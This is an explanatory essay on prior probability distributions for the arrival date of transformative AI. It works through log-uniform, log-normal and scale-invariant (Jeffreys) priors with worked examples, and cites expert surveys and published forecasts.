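# Priors over the time until transformative AI: log-uniform, scale-invariant and semi-informative

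## What a prior over AI timelines is

An AI timeline is a forecast of when artificial intelligence will reach a given milestone, such as outperforming people at nearly every kind of work. Because nobody knows the date, a careful forecaster gives a probability distribution over possible dates instead of a single year. A prior is the distribution a forecaster holds before taking a given body of evidence into account. Philosophers, statisticians and AI researchers have proposed several priors for the arrival of advanced AI, mostly for people who cannot say whether it will take years, decades or centuries.

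### Which event

Forecasters use several terms for the event, with different meanings. *Transformative AI* is AI whose effects on society are comparable to those of the industrial revolution. Holden Karnofsky set out the term in 2016 in *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, published by the grant-maker Open Philanthropy (since renamed Coefficient Giving). He listed several ways AI could qualify. It might be able to do all the work of the scientists who develop some world-changing technology. It might perform the tasks that made up most full-time jobs in 2016, at roughly human cost. Or an AI-centred technology, such as surveillance or autonomous weapons, might drive the transition itself. A system could therefore count as transformative while lacking many human abilities.

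Transformative AI is loosely defined. Luke Muehlhauser concedes in *What Open Philanthropy Means by "Transformative AI"* that most people who encounter the definition misunderstand it, and Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone (2019) say in *The Transformative Potential of Artificial Intelligence* that it is far from obvious what a change comparable to the industrial revolution would involve.

*Artificial general intelligence* (AGI) and *human-level AI* describe what a system can do, regardless of its effects. Tom Davidson's *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines* (2021) defines AGI as computer programs that can perform virtually any cognitive task as well as any human, at no greater cost. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026) requires only most economically valuable work, at or above human level, across a wide range of domains.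 AI can also be capable of work years before it is used to do it. In *My AI Opinions*, on Astral Codex Ten, the blogger Scott Alexander separates the time when AI could do 90% of knowledge-work jobs from the time when it actually does at least half of them, and gives only a 50% chance that the gap is under ten years.

Small changes in wording move the dates by decades. In *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues (2024) asked AI researchers when "high-level machine intelligence" would arrive, meaning that unaided machines could do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. The combined forecast was a 50% chance by 2047. When they asked instead when all occupations would become fully automatable, the 50% date was 2116, although a machine that can do every task can presumably do every job. In the next round of the survey, answered in December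 2024, the two dates were 2042 and 2098, according to *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), an article in the Hungarian outlet Portfolio. The surveyors could not explain why the gap is so large.

Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* reports a Cybernews poll of October 2026 in which 22.3% of 103 researchers held that AGI already exists. The poll's definition required AGI to perform at least at the level of a well-trained person across a wide range of intellectual tasks. It was a small online poll, but it is a reason to be careful with the phrase "has not happened yet", which is true or false only of a particular milestone. Much of the reasoning about priors depends on that phrase.

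### Reading a distribution

A hypothetical forecaster is sure that some invention will arrive within a century. She divides her belief among four periods and spreads it evenly within each.

| Years from now | Probability | Density per year | Cumulative probability at the end | Hazard rate in the period's first year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0–10 | 40% | 4% | 40% | 4% |
| 10–20 | 20% | 2% | 60% | 3.3% |
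| 20–40 | 20% | 1% | 80% | 2.5% |
| 40–100 | 20% | 0.33% | 100% | 1.7% |

The *density* is the probability per unit of time. The periods 10–20 and 20–40 each have a 20% probability, but the later period is twice as long, so its density is half as high. The *cumulative probability* is the chance that the invention has arrived by a given date. Surveyors often use it to combine answers. Grace and colleagues averaged their respondents' cumulative curves, so 2047 is the year when the average curve crosses 50%, which may not be any one researcher's answer.

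The *mode* is the point of highest density, here anywhere in the first ten years. The *median* is the point at which the cumulative probability reaches 50%. She has 40% by year 10 and needs half of the next 20%, so her median is 15 years. The *mean* is the average wait, with each possible wait weighted by its probability. The midpoints of the four periods are 5, 15, 30 and 70 years, which gives

0.4 × 5 + 0.2 × 15 + 0.2 × 30 + 0.2 × 70 = 25 years.

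The last row contributes 14 of those 25 years. If she stretched that row to run from year 40 to year 1,000, its midpoint would move to 520 and her mean would rise to 115 years, while her median would stay at 15. Her mean would be infinite if she allowed any chance that the invention never comes, which is another good reason for forecasters to report medians.

The same pull appears when surveyors average many people's answers. In 2012 and 2013, Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom asked researchers for the year by which they saw a 50% chance of high-level machine intelligence, defined as a system able to do most human professions as well as a typical human. The median answer was 2040 and the mean was 2081, according to *Future progress in artificial intelligence* (2025), a late posting of the results.

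The mode and median can also differ, and readers confuse them. In *AI 2027*, Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) built a detailed scenario around 2027, their modal year. They later added a note that they did not know exactly when AGI would arrive and that their medians were somewhat later than 2027.

The *hazard rate* is the chance of arrival per year, given that arrival has not happened yet. The forecaster's density for year 11, which is the probability she gives today to arrival in that year, is 2%. She gives a 60% probability to no arrival in the first ten years, so the hazard rate for year 11 is 2/60, or 3.3%. This is the probability she will give to arrival in year 11 on the first day of that year if she is still waiting. Within each row the hazard rate rises, because the density stays flat while the remaining probability shrinks. She has ruled out arrival after year 100, so the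 hazard rate reaches 100% in that year, an odd feature shared by all distributions with a hard end-point.

### Bayes' rule and the wait so far

Bayes' rule gives the change in a belief when evidence comes in. For a hypothesis H and evidence E,

P(H | E) = P(E | H) × P(H) / P(E).

P(H) is the prior probability of the hypothesis. P(E | H) is the probability of the evidence if the hypothesis is true, and P(E) is the probability of the evidence overall. The result, P(H | E), is the posterior probability.

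Suppose the evidence is that ten years have passed without the invention. This evidence has probability zero if the arrival date falls within those ten years and probability one if it falls later. Applying the rule therefore removes the first row of the table and divides the other rows by the remaining 60%, so each of the three later periods now has a probability of one third. The new median is year 30, the middle of the 20–40 period. After ten years of waiting, our forecaster's median remaining wait has risen from 15 years to 20.

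Her estimate falls because each year without the invention is evidence that it is hard. Suppose an invention is either easy, with a hazard rate of 10% a year, or hard, with a hazard rate of 1%, and she gives each possibility 50%. The probability of ten years passing without the invention is 0.9^10, or about 0.35, if it is easy, and 0.99^10, or about 0.90, if it is hard. By Bayes' rule, the probability that it is easy falls to 0.35 / (0.35 + 0.90), or 28%. Her hazard rate for the coming year falls from 5.5% to 3.5% because she has learnt that the invention is probably hard, not because the invention has changed. If she had known from the start that the hazard rate was 10%, ten years without the invention would have left her estimate at 10%.

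### Priors and final forecasts

People use the word "prior" for beliefs at quite different stages. Davidson helps to distinguish them with a thought experiment about someone who went into isolation in 1956, the year of the Dartmouth workshop, which historians usually treat as the start of AI research. Each year a messenger gives her figures on the effort going into the field and tells her that AGI does not exist yet, but nothing else.

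Her belief on the day she went in is a prior formed before any evidence about how the research would go. It rests at most on general knowledge, such as how long ambitious projects tend to take. Her belief decades later, still in isolation, also takes into account that AGI has not yet been developed. This belief is a posterior relative to 1956, but still a prior relative to everything she has not seen, including what current systems can do, how fast they are improving, what experts expect, and economic trends. She has a final forecast once she comes out and weighs this evidence.

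A prior is easy to confuse with a final forecast because both can be stated as a probability by some date. Davidson's central estimate was about 8% for AGI by 2036, while Alexander gives 50% by 2034. Their definitions and dates of writing differ, but the two figures would be compatible even if those matched, because Davidson deliberately left out the evidence about particular AI systems that Alexander relies on. One person could hold the lower number as a prior and the higher as a final forecast. Using a published final forecast as a prior is also a mistake if it is then updated on progress its author already counted.

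### Total time and remaining time

The invented example counted time from the day of the forecast, but for AI the count starts in 1956, so elapsed time in 2026 is 70 years. Remaining time runs from the date of the forecast to arrival, and total time is the sum of elapsed and remaining time. A forecaster can place a prior on either remaining time or total time, and the same table of probabilities implies different forecasts depending on which one it describes.

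Suppose forty years pass without the invention. If the forecaster meant her table as a distribution over total time, only the last row is still possible. That row spreads its probability evenly over sixty years, so the chance of arrival in the next decade is 10/60, or 17%. If she meant it as a distribution over remaining time and applies it again from year 40, the chance is 40%, the same as at the outset. If she reapplies it every year, her forecast never depends on how long she has waited.

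A forecaster who places a prior on the time remaining until transformative AI cannot then lower the probability of early arrival because of the past 70 years. Every possible remaining time is equally compatible with nothing having happened up to today, so Bayes' rule leaves the prior unchanged. Someone might defend starting the prior from today on the ground that the early decades of AI, with their tiny computers, tell us little about the present. That is an argument about which past years count as real attempts, and forecasters who rely on it need to make it openly.

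### Deep uncertainty, and why "no idea" is not a distribution

Uncertainty about AI timelines is deep in the sense that forecasters have no agreed model of how transformative AI would come about, and plausible answers differ by a factor of ten or more. An insurer can use past records to estimate quite closely how many houses will burn next year, though not which ones. AI forecasters have no such records. As Sarma and colleagues point out, the field lacks resolved forecasts to check a method against. They also find that people with similar training, in the same organisations and looking at the same data, often reach very different conclusions, so agreeing on definitions would not settle matters either.

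Stated views vary widely. Karnofsky's 2016 post quotes the AI researcher Andrew Ng, who thought that AI might turn evil hundreds or perhaps thousands of years from now. In January 2025 Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, expected AI smarter than almost all humans at almost all things, most likely in 2026 or 2027. Ng's remark is at least ten years old, and published forecasts have since moved much earlier, but one person's forecast can still cover a wide range. The philosopher Toby Ord, who quotes Amodei in Forethought's *Broad Timelines*, gives an 80% interval of 3 to 100 years for transformative AI.

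When evidence is this hard to interpret, the starting distribution keeps much of its influence. Bayes' rule multiplies the prior odds of a hypothesis by how many times more likely the evidence is if the hypothesis is true than if it is false. If two forecasters give 10% and 50% to arrival within ten years, evidence that is twice as likely if arrival is that near moves them to 18% and 67%, so they still disagree widely. Evidence a hundred times as likely would move them to 92% and 99%, and their starting points would hardly matter. Disputes about AI timelines persist partly because few arguments offer evidence that everyone agrees is that strong.

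Having no opinion about when transformative AI will arrive does not determine a distribution, because the same ignorance can be described in different ways. Suppose two people know only that the wait is between 1 and 100 years. One spreads her belief evenly over the years, so she gives arrival before year 10 a probability of 9/99, or 9%. The other spreads his belief evenly over the pace of research, meaning the share of the whole job that researchers finish each year, which must lie between 1% and 100%. A wait of under ten years requires a pace above 10%, so he gives it a probability of 90/99, or 91%.

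An even spread over years makes a stronger assumption than it appears to, though most people instinctively favor it because the question asks about years. Extending the range from 100 to 1,000 years, only out of caution, cuts the chance of arrival before year 10 from 9% to 0.9%.

Statisticians have two standard "uninformative" priors for an unknown chance of success, one from Laplace and one from Jeffreys, and they can give different forecasts. Davidson applied both to the yearly chance of AGI, starting in 1956 and counting every year up to 2020 as a failure. Laplace's prior gave a 20% chance of AGI by 2036, and Jeffreys's gave 11%.

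## Uncertainty over the exponent: the log-uniform prior

The two people who knew only that a wait would last between 1 and 100 years disagreed about the chance of its ending before year 10. One spread her belief evenly over years and gave 9%, while the other spread it evenly over the pace of research and gave 91%. If they had spread their belief evenly over orders of magnitude, both would have given 50%. The range from 1 to 100 years contains two factors of ten, 1 to 10 and 10 to 100, and each gets half the probability. The range of paces, from 1% to 100% of the job a year, also contains two, and they meet at 10% a year, which is a 10-year wait.

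This is the log-uniform prior. It suits a forecaster who does not know how many digits the number of years will have.

### From the exponent to the years

Write the remaining time T as 10^X. An exponent X of 0 means one year, 1 means ten years and 3 means a thousand. The forecaster chooses a shortest possible wait, a, and a longest, b, and treats all values of X between log a and log b as equally likely. The chance that the wait is at most t years is then the share of the exponent's range that lies below log t:

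P(T ≤ t) = (log t − log a) / (log b − log a) = ln(t/a) / ln(b/a).

The base of the logarithm cancels, so the natural logarithm, ln, will do. The density is the slope of this curve, and since the slope of ln t is 1/t,

density at t = 1 / (t ln(b/a)).

A year ten times further off therefore gets a tenth of the probability. But each tenfold range, such as 10 to 100 years, contains ten times as many years as the one before it, so every tenfold range has the same total probability.

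The cumulative probability reaches one half when ln(t/a) is half of ln(b/a), so the median is √(ab). The mean is the integral of t times its density from a to b. The t cancels, leaving the constant 1/ln(b/a), so the mean is (b − a)/ln(b/a).

Suppose a forecaster has a log-uniform prior over 1 to 1,000 years. She assigns a probability of one third to each of the ranges 1–10, 10–100 and 100–1,000 years. Her median is √1,000, or 31.6 years. Her 80% interval leaves out a tenth of the exponent's range at each end, so it runs from 10^0.3 to 10^2.7, or 2 to 501 years. Her mean is 999/6.91, about 145 years, and the 100–1,000 range contributes 130 of those years. She gives a 72% chance that transformative AI arrives sooner than the mean.

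With a uniform prior on the same range, she would assign a 0.9% chance to arrival before year 10 and a 90% chance to a wait of more than a century. Her median would be 500 years.

### Problems of unknown difficulty

The formulas' convenience is no reason to believe them, but Owen Cotton-Barratt gave one in *How to treat problems of unknown difficulty*, an essay for the Global Priorities Project, a research group. He wanted to know how to divide money among problems such as building an economical fusion reactor, settling the Goldbach conjecture in number theory or producing a machine superintelligence. Giving a laptop to every child is also hard, but someone could estimate its cost fairly well. Nobody can estimate what it would cost to settle the Goldbach conjecture, even to within a factor of ten.

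He defines a problem's difficulty, D, as the amount of resources needed to solve it completely, and assumes that any smaller amount achieves nothing. He limits the argument to problems that people need to solve only once and that don't closely resemble any problem of known difficulty.

His main premise is that we do not know the order of magnitude of D. His test for this is that, for any X, we should give at most 30% to D lying between X and 10X. He says the 30% can go up or down, depending on how much uncertainty one wants to require. The prior from 1 to 1,000 years narrowly fails, since it gives 33% to each factor of ten. To pass, it would have to extend to about 2,150 years.

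He then pictures the forecaster's beliefs as a curve over difficulty on a logarithmic scale. The curve should be smooth, because this much uncertainty blurs any sharp features. It should probably have one peak, unless she has distinct ideas about how people might solve the problem. It cannot be narrow, or it would fail the 30% test. A smooth, wide curve is close to flat over short stretches, and a flat curve on this scale is log-uniform. Cotton-Barratt therefore replaces the curve with a flat box between the lowest and highest plausible difficulties. He thinks the box is never wrong by much more than a factor of two over the central range of his example.

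His claim holds up fairly well for a bell curve. A curve that just passes the 30% test has a standard deviation of about 1.3 orders of magnitude. Its height is 74% of the maximum at a factor of ten from the peak, and about 30% at a factor of a hundred. So the flat box approximates the curve well in the middle but poorly near the ends.

Under the log-uniform prior, each doubling of total resources within the range adds the same chance of success, about 10 percentage points if the range spans a factor of 1,000. If z resources have been used without success, Cotton-Barratt removes the probability below z and rescales the rest.

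He acknowledges that this breaks down in some cases. A curve cannot be flat everywhere, because the total probability would not come to one. Some problems include a predictable task of known size, say 1,000 units, on top of the unknown part, so belief about the total starts at 1,000 and may be concentrated just above it. Others have a slow but sure solution, say at 100,000 units, which puts a spike there. Sometimes we can also see that success is not imminent. For example, another $100 today will almost certainly not give us fusion. He replies that a funder should care about how extra resources affect the whole course of the work, and that the stretch where success is visibly out of reach matters little to that. I don't think this reply helps a forecaster much, because anyone estimating the chance of arrival next year needs that stretch of the curve.

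A commenter on the Global Priorities Project essay raised another problem by asking how long to expect to practise *Wingardium Leviosa*, the levitation spell from the Harry Potter books, before it worked. Cotton-Barratt agreed that he had assumed the task was possible, and suggested using the model only for the case where it is. Suppose a forecaster gives an 80% chance that an invention is possible and, if so, a log-uniform wait of 1 to 1,000 years. Her chance of arrival before year 10 is 80% of one third, or 27%. If the invention has not arrived by then, her probability that it is possible falls from 80% to 73% by Bayes' rule, because the chance of seeing no invention in ten years is two thirds if it is possible and one if it is not.

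Another commenter doubted that technical progress is a matter of complete success or failure, and Cotton-Barratt accepted that it often is not. The commenter also asked whether the difficulty of any set of solved problems had in fact followed the Pareto distribution, a related model that the essay discusses. The same question applies to the box, because the essay derives the shape from what a person does not know and does not check it against a record of past problems.

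The argument also concerns total resources, counted from the start of work on a problem. It applies to years only if resources arrive at a steady rate, which they have not done in AI. To apply it to remaining time, a forecaster also has to set aside the effort already spent. Cotton-Barratt's premises do not justify either step.

### What the bounds do

Astronomers face a similar problem when estimating how common alien civilisations are. *On the Likelihood of Observing Extragalactic Civilizations* (2020) gives equal weight to each order of magnitude of the rate at which they appear, then remarks that "the question shifts to the endpoints". The choice of endpoints matters in the same way for AI timelines, as the table shows.

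| Shortest and longest wait | Arrival within 1 year | Arrival before year 10 | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year to 100 years | 0% | 50% | 10 years | 21 years |
| 1 year to 1,000 years | 0% | 33% | 32 years | 145 years |
| 1 year to 10,000 years | 0% | 25% | 100 years | 1,086 years |
| 1 month to 1,000 years | 26% | 51% | 9 years | 106 years |
| 1 day to 1,000 years | 46% | 64% | 1.7 years | 78 years |

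Under a log-uniform prior, raising the upper bound from 100 to 10,000 years halves the chance of arrival before year 10. Under a uniform prior, the same change would cut it about a hundredfold, from 9% to 0.09%. A forecaster's uncertainty about the longest possible wait therefore affects her near-term forecast much less with a log-uniform prior.

But her answer now depends on the lower bound, which hardly matters under a uniform prior. A day and a year are about 2.6 factors of ten apart, nearly as many as the three between a year and a millennium. If she sets the shortest wait at one day, just to be cautious, she gives a 46% chance to arrival within a year. She also has no reason to stop at a day, and lowering the bound to an hour would raise that chance further.

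To choose a sensible lower bound, she needs to know something about the world, such as how long it takes to build and deploy a large computer system. She can reasonably use this knowledge, but she should say that she is using it. The 33% in the second row depends on ruling out the first year completely.

An even more spread-out prior does not remove the difficulty. Lacki (2016) took logarithms twice in *The Log Log Prior for the Frequency of Extraterrestrial Intelligences*, so that his prior could cover chances of intelligence evolving at a suitable site as small as 1 in 10^(10^122). He used the number of possible genome sequences to set a lower limit and found an 18% chance that aliens exist within the observable universe. His results ranged from 1.4% to 47% under other assumptions about the lower limit and about how often intelligence can appear on one planet.

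### The chance of arrival as the wait goes on

The hazard rate is the density divided by the probability that arrival has not happened yet. For the log-uniform prior that probability is

1 − ln(t/a)/ln(b/a) = ln(b/t)/ln(b/a).

Dividing the density by it cancels ln(b/a) and leaves

hazard rate at t = 1 / (t ln(b/t)).

The hazard rate doesn't depend on the lower bound, because once t years have passed it no longer matters how short the wait might have been. With an upper bound of 1,000 years, the hazard rate is 14.5% a year at year 1 and 2.2% a year at year 10. These are instantaneous rates, and the rate falls so fast at first that the chance of arrival between year 1 and year 2 is only 10%.

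The hazard rate is lowest when t ln(b/t) is largest. The slope of that expression is ln(b/t) − 1, which is zero when t = b/e. For an upper bound of 1,000 years, the hazard rate reaches its minimum of 0.27% a year at year 368. It then rises to 1% at year 900 and 10% at year 990, and grows without limit as t approaches b.

If ten years pass without arrival, the forecaster's belief is log-uniform from 10 to 1,000 years. Her median for the total wait is now √10,000, or 100 years, of which 90 remain. Her initial median was 31.6 years, so after a decade the median remaining wait is about three times as long. She gives a 15% chance of arrival in the following ten years.

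Some of this follows from uncertainty about the exponent and some from her choice of bounds, and one way to tell them apart is to move the bounds. With an upper bound of 100 years, the median wait rises from 10 years at the outset to 22 after a decade without the invention. With an upper bound of 10,000 years, it rises from 100 to 306. The wait lengthens in both cases because a decade without the invention is evidence that it is hard. The hazard rate still falls through the middle of the range for the same reason. But the 90-year wait depends heavily on the upper bound.

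The late rise in the hazard rate comes entirely from the upper bound. The forecaster picked 1,000 years because it is a round number, but in the formula it acts as a deadline. She does not think that AI becomes more likely in the year 990 because the year 1,000 is close. The lower bound has a similar effect at the other end. Her hazard rate is zero for the first year and then jumps to 14.5%, its highest value for centuries. The mean of 145 years also depends mostly on the upper bound, as the table shows.

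Even inside the bounds, the density is always highest at the earliest date. On *Forecasting thread AI timelines* (2020), where people posted forecasts for human-level AGI, one participant objected to a forecast with this property. He pointed out that it gave the next few years more probability than any later period of the same length, although there was plenty of information against arrival within months. He suggested a bump some years ahead, followed by a slow decline. His information was about AI, so it belongs in an update and not in a prior formed without it. But a forecaster who already has that information should update on it, so that her density no longer peaks at the earliest date.

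### The log-normal alternative

The obvious fix is a log-normal distribution, which keeps the uncertainty over the exponent but has no edges. The exponent X follows a bell curve instead of a uniform distribution, so the forecaster thinks some orders of magnitude are more likely than others but rules none out.

*On the Likelihood of Observing Extragalactic Civilizations* defends its log-uniform prior by noting that this kind of uncertainty arises when many modestly uncertain factors contribute to a quantity, as when astronomers multiply seven rough estimates to guess the number of civilisations. This is a better argument for a log-normal prior, because multiplying numbers adds their logarithms, and the sum of many independent uncertain quantities tends towards a bell curve, not a flat one. If each of seven independent factors has a standard deviation of a factor of three, their product has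 one of about a factor of 18, or 1.26 orders of magnitude.

A commenter on *Update to Samotsvety AGI timelines*, a set of forecasts by the forecasting group Samotsvety, gives another reason. He supposes that a forecaster's estimate of the years until AGI is as likely to be twice the true number as half of it. This supports working on a logarithmic scale, but it is consistent with both shapes, since the log-uniform prior is just as symmetrical around its median on that scale. A bell curve also requires assuming that errors of a factor of two are more likely than errors of a factor of a hundred, which seems fair for most estimates.

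For comparison, a log-normal prior with the same median (31.6 years) and 80% interval (2 to 501 years) has a standard deviation of 0.94 orders of magnitude. It puts 24% of its probability between 1 and 10 years, 41% between 10 and 100, and 24% between 100 and 1,000. The remaining 11% is split equally between waits of under a year and waits of over 1,000 years, which the log-uniform prior excluded. The chance of arrival before year 10 is 30%, close to the log-uniform prior's 33%.

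| Year | Hazard rate, log-uniform (1 to 1,000 years) | Hazard rate, matching log-normal |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 14.5% | 5.4% |
| 10 | 2.2% | 2.3% |
| 100 | 0.43% | 0.54% |
| 368 | 0.27% | 0.21% |
| 900 | 1.1% | 0.10% |
| 990 | 10% | 0.09% |

The log-normal and log-uniform priors agree closely from year 10 to year 100 but diverge near the bounds. After ten years without arrival, the median remaining wait is 62 years under the log-normal and 90 under the log-uniform. Both waits are longer than they were at the start.

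The log-normal has the bump that the commenter on *Forecasting thread AI timelines* wanted, but with uncertainty this wide, the density peaks inconveniently early, less than four months after the forecast. Its mean is 323 years, more than twice that of the log-uniform prior, because it gives a few per cent probability to waits of over a millennium. Choosing a bell curve also leaves open how thick the tails should be. One answer to the forum question *What's a good probability distribution family to use for AGI timelines?* calls the log-normal "a good first guess" but finds its tails too small at both ends. Among other options, it suggests the log-logistic, which has a similar shape with thicker tails. A log-logistic with the same median and 80% interval raises the chance of a wait beyond 10,000 years from 0.4% to 1%, which matters for the mean but hardly affects the median.

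A forecast can lean towards later dates, as a log-normal does, without much doubt about the order of magnitude. In *Tick, tock, tick, tock… BING*, Shane Legg (2009) gave a distribution for roughly human-level AGI with its mode at about 2025, its mean at 2028 and a 90% region from 2018 to 2036. That region was about 8 to 26 years away at the end of 2009, a factor of little more than three, so the forecast fails Cotton-Barratt's 30% test by a wide margin. In the comments, Carl Shulman objected that other people with comparable knowledge of AI and neuroscience would not give such tightly clustered dates, so Legg needed to explain why they disagreed. Legg replied that few people followed both fields with AGI in mind, and that those he had asked gave roughly similar estimates, though he admitted they might be a biased sample.

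Recent forecasts are wider, but a log-normal does not quite fit them either. In his Forethought essay, Toby Ord gives an 80% interval of 3 to 100 years and a median of 2038, about 12 years after he wrote. The median is about four times the lower end, while the upper end is about eight times the median. In a log-normal the two ratios would be equal. Ord also reproduces Daniel Kokotajlo's forecast for AI that matches top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. It is skewed the same way, with a 10% chance within one year, a median of four years and a 10% chance of more than 25.

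A forecaster with two different stories about how AGI might come could easily end up with a shape like this. In *Forecasting thread AI timelines*, Ethan Perez gave a 25% chance that researchers would reach AGI by scaling up and combining existing techniques, with a median of 2029. He gave the other 75% to paths that needed fundamental breakthroughs, and spread most of it evenly over the years to 2100. Cotton-Barratt allowed for this exception when he said that the curve would probably have a single peak. Once a forecaster has definite ideas about how AGI might be developed, it is better to give each idea its own distribution than to look for one curve that covers them all.

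## Scale invariance and improper priors

A log-uniform prior needs a shortest and a longest possible wait, and a very unsure forecaster may have no good reason to choose particular values. Some statisticians and physicists have argued that she can start without these bounds, because complete ignorance about the wait determines the shape of her prior. Their argument begins with her choice of time unit.

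### Counting in days or in years

A scale-invariant prior has the same formula in every unit of time, so a forecaster who thinks in days and another who thinks in years can write down the same function and agree. This is a stronger requirement than being able to convert a prior from one unit to another, which is always possible. For example, a median wait of 30 years is also about 10,950 days. A log-normal with a median of "30" is not scale-invariant, because it would mean 30 days to one forecaster and 30 years to the other.

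Let f(t) be the density at a wait of t years, and suppose that a year contains c of some other unit, with c = 365 for days. The same wait is then ct days long. If the same function also gives the density per day, the density at this wait is f(ct) per day, or c·f(ct) per year. The two people agree only if

c·f(ct) = f(t)

for every wait t and every unit c. Setting t = 1 gives f(c) = f(1)/c. Since c can be any positive number, we can rename it t:

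f(t) = f(1)/t.

The density must be proportional to 1/t. Between any two bounds this is the log-uniform prior, but nothing in the derivation supplies the bounds.

### Waits, rates and powers

The 1/t density also keeps its form when we switch from the wait, t, to the pace of research, λ = 1/t, the two quantities behind the earlier answers of 9% and 91%. A small step dλ in the pace corresponds to a step of dλ/λ² in the wait, so we multiply a density over waits by 1/λ² to get a density over paces. A density of 1/t, which equals λ, becomes λ × 1/λ² = 1/λ. A uniform density over waits becomes 1/λ², so someone who uses it to express no opinion about the wait heavily favors slow research.

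The log-uniform prior also keeps its form when t is raised to a nonzero power. If u = t^m, then ln u = m ln t, so a belief spread evenly over ln t is also spread evenly over ln u.

The symbol λ can also stand for a constant but unknown hazard rate, in which case the wait t has density λe^(−λt). If we express ignorance about the rate by weighting each value by 1/λ, the factors of λ cancel, and integrating e^(−λt) over all rates gives 1/t, the same prior over waits.

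The geophysicist Harold Jeffreys recommended this prior for positive quantities in *Theory of Probability*, first published in 1939. In one of his examples, a law relating a substance's mass and volume can be written equally well with its density or the reciprocal, specific volume. In another, some experiments measure the charge of the electron and others its square. In both cases, a uniform prior on one quantity contradicts a uniform prior on the other. Jeffreys complained that statisticians treated the uniform prior as compulsory because Bayes and Laplace had used it. Robert, Chopin and Rousseau (2008), in *Harold Jeffreys's Theory of Probability Revisited*, point out that Lhoste had already made the argument for 1/t in 1923.

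Statisticians now use the name "Jeffreys prior" for a more general rule, which Jeffreys (1946) published in *An invariant form for the prior probability in estimation problems*. The prior behind Davidson's 11% is that rule applied to a chance of success, and it has a different formula.

The physicist Edwin Jaynes made the argument from units more carefully in *Prior Probabilities* (1968). He starts from the rule that the same prior information should lead to the same prior probabilities. He then imagines two observers whose watches run at different speeds. Both time the same random events, and neither has any idea how quickly the events come. Since they have the same information, they must use the same prior function for the rate λ, and the equation above follows with λ in place of t. Jaynes also gives a test for this kind of ignorance, which is that if a change of scale would make the problem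 look different to someone, she already knew something about its scale.

He thought that Jeffreys had made the rule too broad, because a quantity must be a *scale parameter*, one that only stretches or shrinks the problem, and not just positive. This matters for AI because adding a fixed number of years is not a change of scale. Total time is 70 years longer than remaining time, so a forecaster can use a 1/t prior for one of them but not for both. A 1/t prior on remaining time gives the same weight to 10 to 100 years from now as to 1 to 10 years. A 1/t prior on total time gives the later period about six times the weight of the earlier one, since ln(170/80) is 0.75 and ln(80/71) is 0.12. The argument from units does not settle which of the two she should choose.

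### A total that is infinite at both ends

A density of 1/t gives the waits between a and b a weight of ln(b/a), so every factor of ten adds about 2.3. There are infinitely many factors of ten above one year and infinitely many below it, so the weight on each side is infinite. No constant can scale an infinite total down to one, so 1/t over all positive waits is not a probability distribution. Statisticians call it an *improper prior*.

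An improper prior still gives the relative weights of finite intervals. Under the log-uniform prior, the range from 1 to 10 years has the same weight as the range from 10 to 100, and a third of the weight of the range from 1 to 1,000. If a forecaster learns that the wait lies between 1 and 1,000 years, she can assign a 33% chance to arrival before year 10. Before learning this, she could not assign a probability to that range or any other, because the range has a weight of 6.9 and the total weight is infinite.

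The log-uniform prior, which is proportional to 1/t, gives infinite weight both to the waits shorter than any chosen length and to the longer ones. Jeffreys called this "a satisfactory feature". He argued that a prior for a quantity with a unit, such as a length of time, must be proportional to some power of it, tⁿ. If n is greater than −1, as it is for a uniform prior, the longer waits have infinite weight and the shorter ones have finite weight, so a person who claimed to know nothing would be certain that the wait was longer than a million years. If n is less than −1, she would be certain that it was shorter than a second. Only n = −1 makes both weights infinite. The odds between "earlier" and "later" are then undefined, which Jeffreys thought was the right way to express ignorance.

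Robert and colleagues call this argument indefensible. Jeffreys was right that every other power of t puts all the weight at one end, but a forecaster can't use undefined odds. If she wants the chance of transformative AI by 2050, the 1/t prior gives her no number, which is different from giving her 50%.

### Immediately or never

A forecaster could try to get a probability by starting with a bounded prior and moving the bounds outwards. Suppose her prior is log-uniform between 1/M and M years. That range spans 2 log₁₀ M factors of ten, and years 1 to 100 span two, so the chance of arrival in those years is 1/log₁₀ M.

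| M | Shortest wait | Before year 1 | Years 1 to 100 | After year 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 9 hours | 50% | 33% | 17% |
| 1 million | 32 seconds | 50% | 17% | 33% |
| 1 trillion | 32 microseconds | 50% | 8% | 42% |

With M at a trillion, she assigns a 19% chance to arrival within the next second. As M grows further, the chance of arrival between any two fixed dates shrinks towards zero. In the limit, she assigns a 50% chance to immediate arrival and 50% to no arrival at all.

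The even split comes from moving both bounds, 1/M and M years, outward at the same pace on a log scale. If the upper bound is M² instead, the range has twice as many factors of ten above one year as below it, and the limit is one third "immediately" and two thirds "never". If the lower bound is 1/M³ and the upper bound is M, the limit is three quarters "immediately" and one quarter "never". If the lower bound stays at one year and only the upper bound rises, all the probability goes to "never". The limit is therefore not unique, because any split is possible depending on how the bounds move.

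A critic raised a version of this objection with Jeffreys, claiming that his rule made every unknown quantity either zero or infinite. Jeffreys replied that the rule assigns infinite total weight to the finite values and does not cover zero or infinity. The rule does give any particular finite range zero probability, but he thought a person who knew nothing about the quantity should find it a remarkable coincidence if it fell in that range. He added that if earlier information had suggested the range, the quantity was not unknown, and the person should use that information.

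His reply works as a defence of the mathematics. Robert and colleagues also trace the paradox to treating an infinite weighting as a probability. But the reply doesn't help someone forecasting AI. People ask about the coming century partly because they have reasons to think AI might transform society in that time, so by Jeffreys's own standard they are not starting from ignorance.

### From total ignorance to 1/t

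Set out step by step, the argument for using 1/t runs as follows.

1. The forecaster knows nothing about the wait except that it is positive.
2. Her information is therefore the same whether she counts in days or in years.
3. The same information should lead to the same prior.
4. Only a prior proportional to 1/t has the same form in every unit.
5. She should therefore use 1/t as her prior.

Jaynes thought it psychologically impossible to quarrel with the rule that the same information should lead to the same prior. Yet he reports that the "personalistic" school of statisticians, led by Leonard Savage, rejected it. On their view, two reasonable people can start from different priors even if they know the same things. A forecaster who agrees with Savage can still choose 1/t, but she doesn't have to choose it just because she is ignorant.

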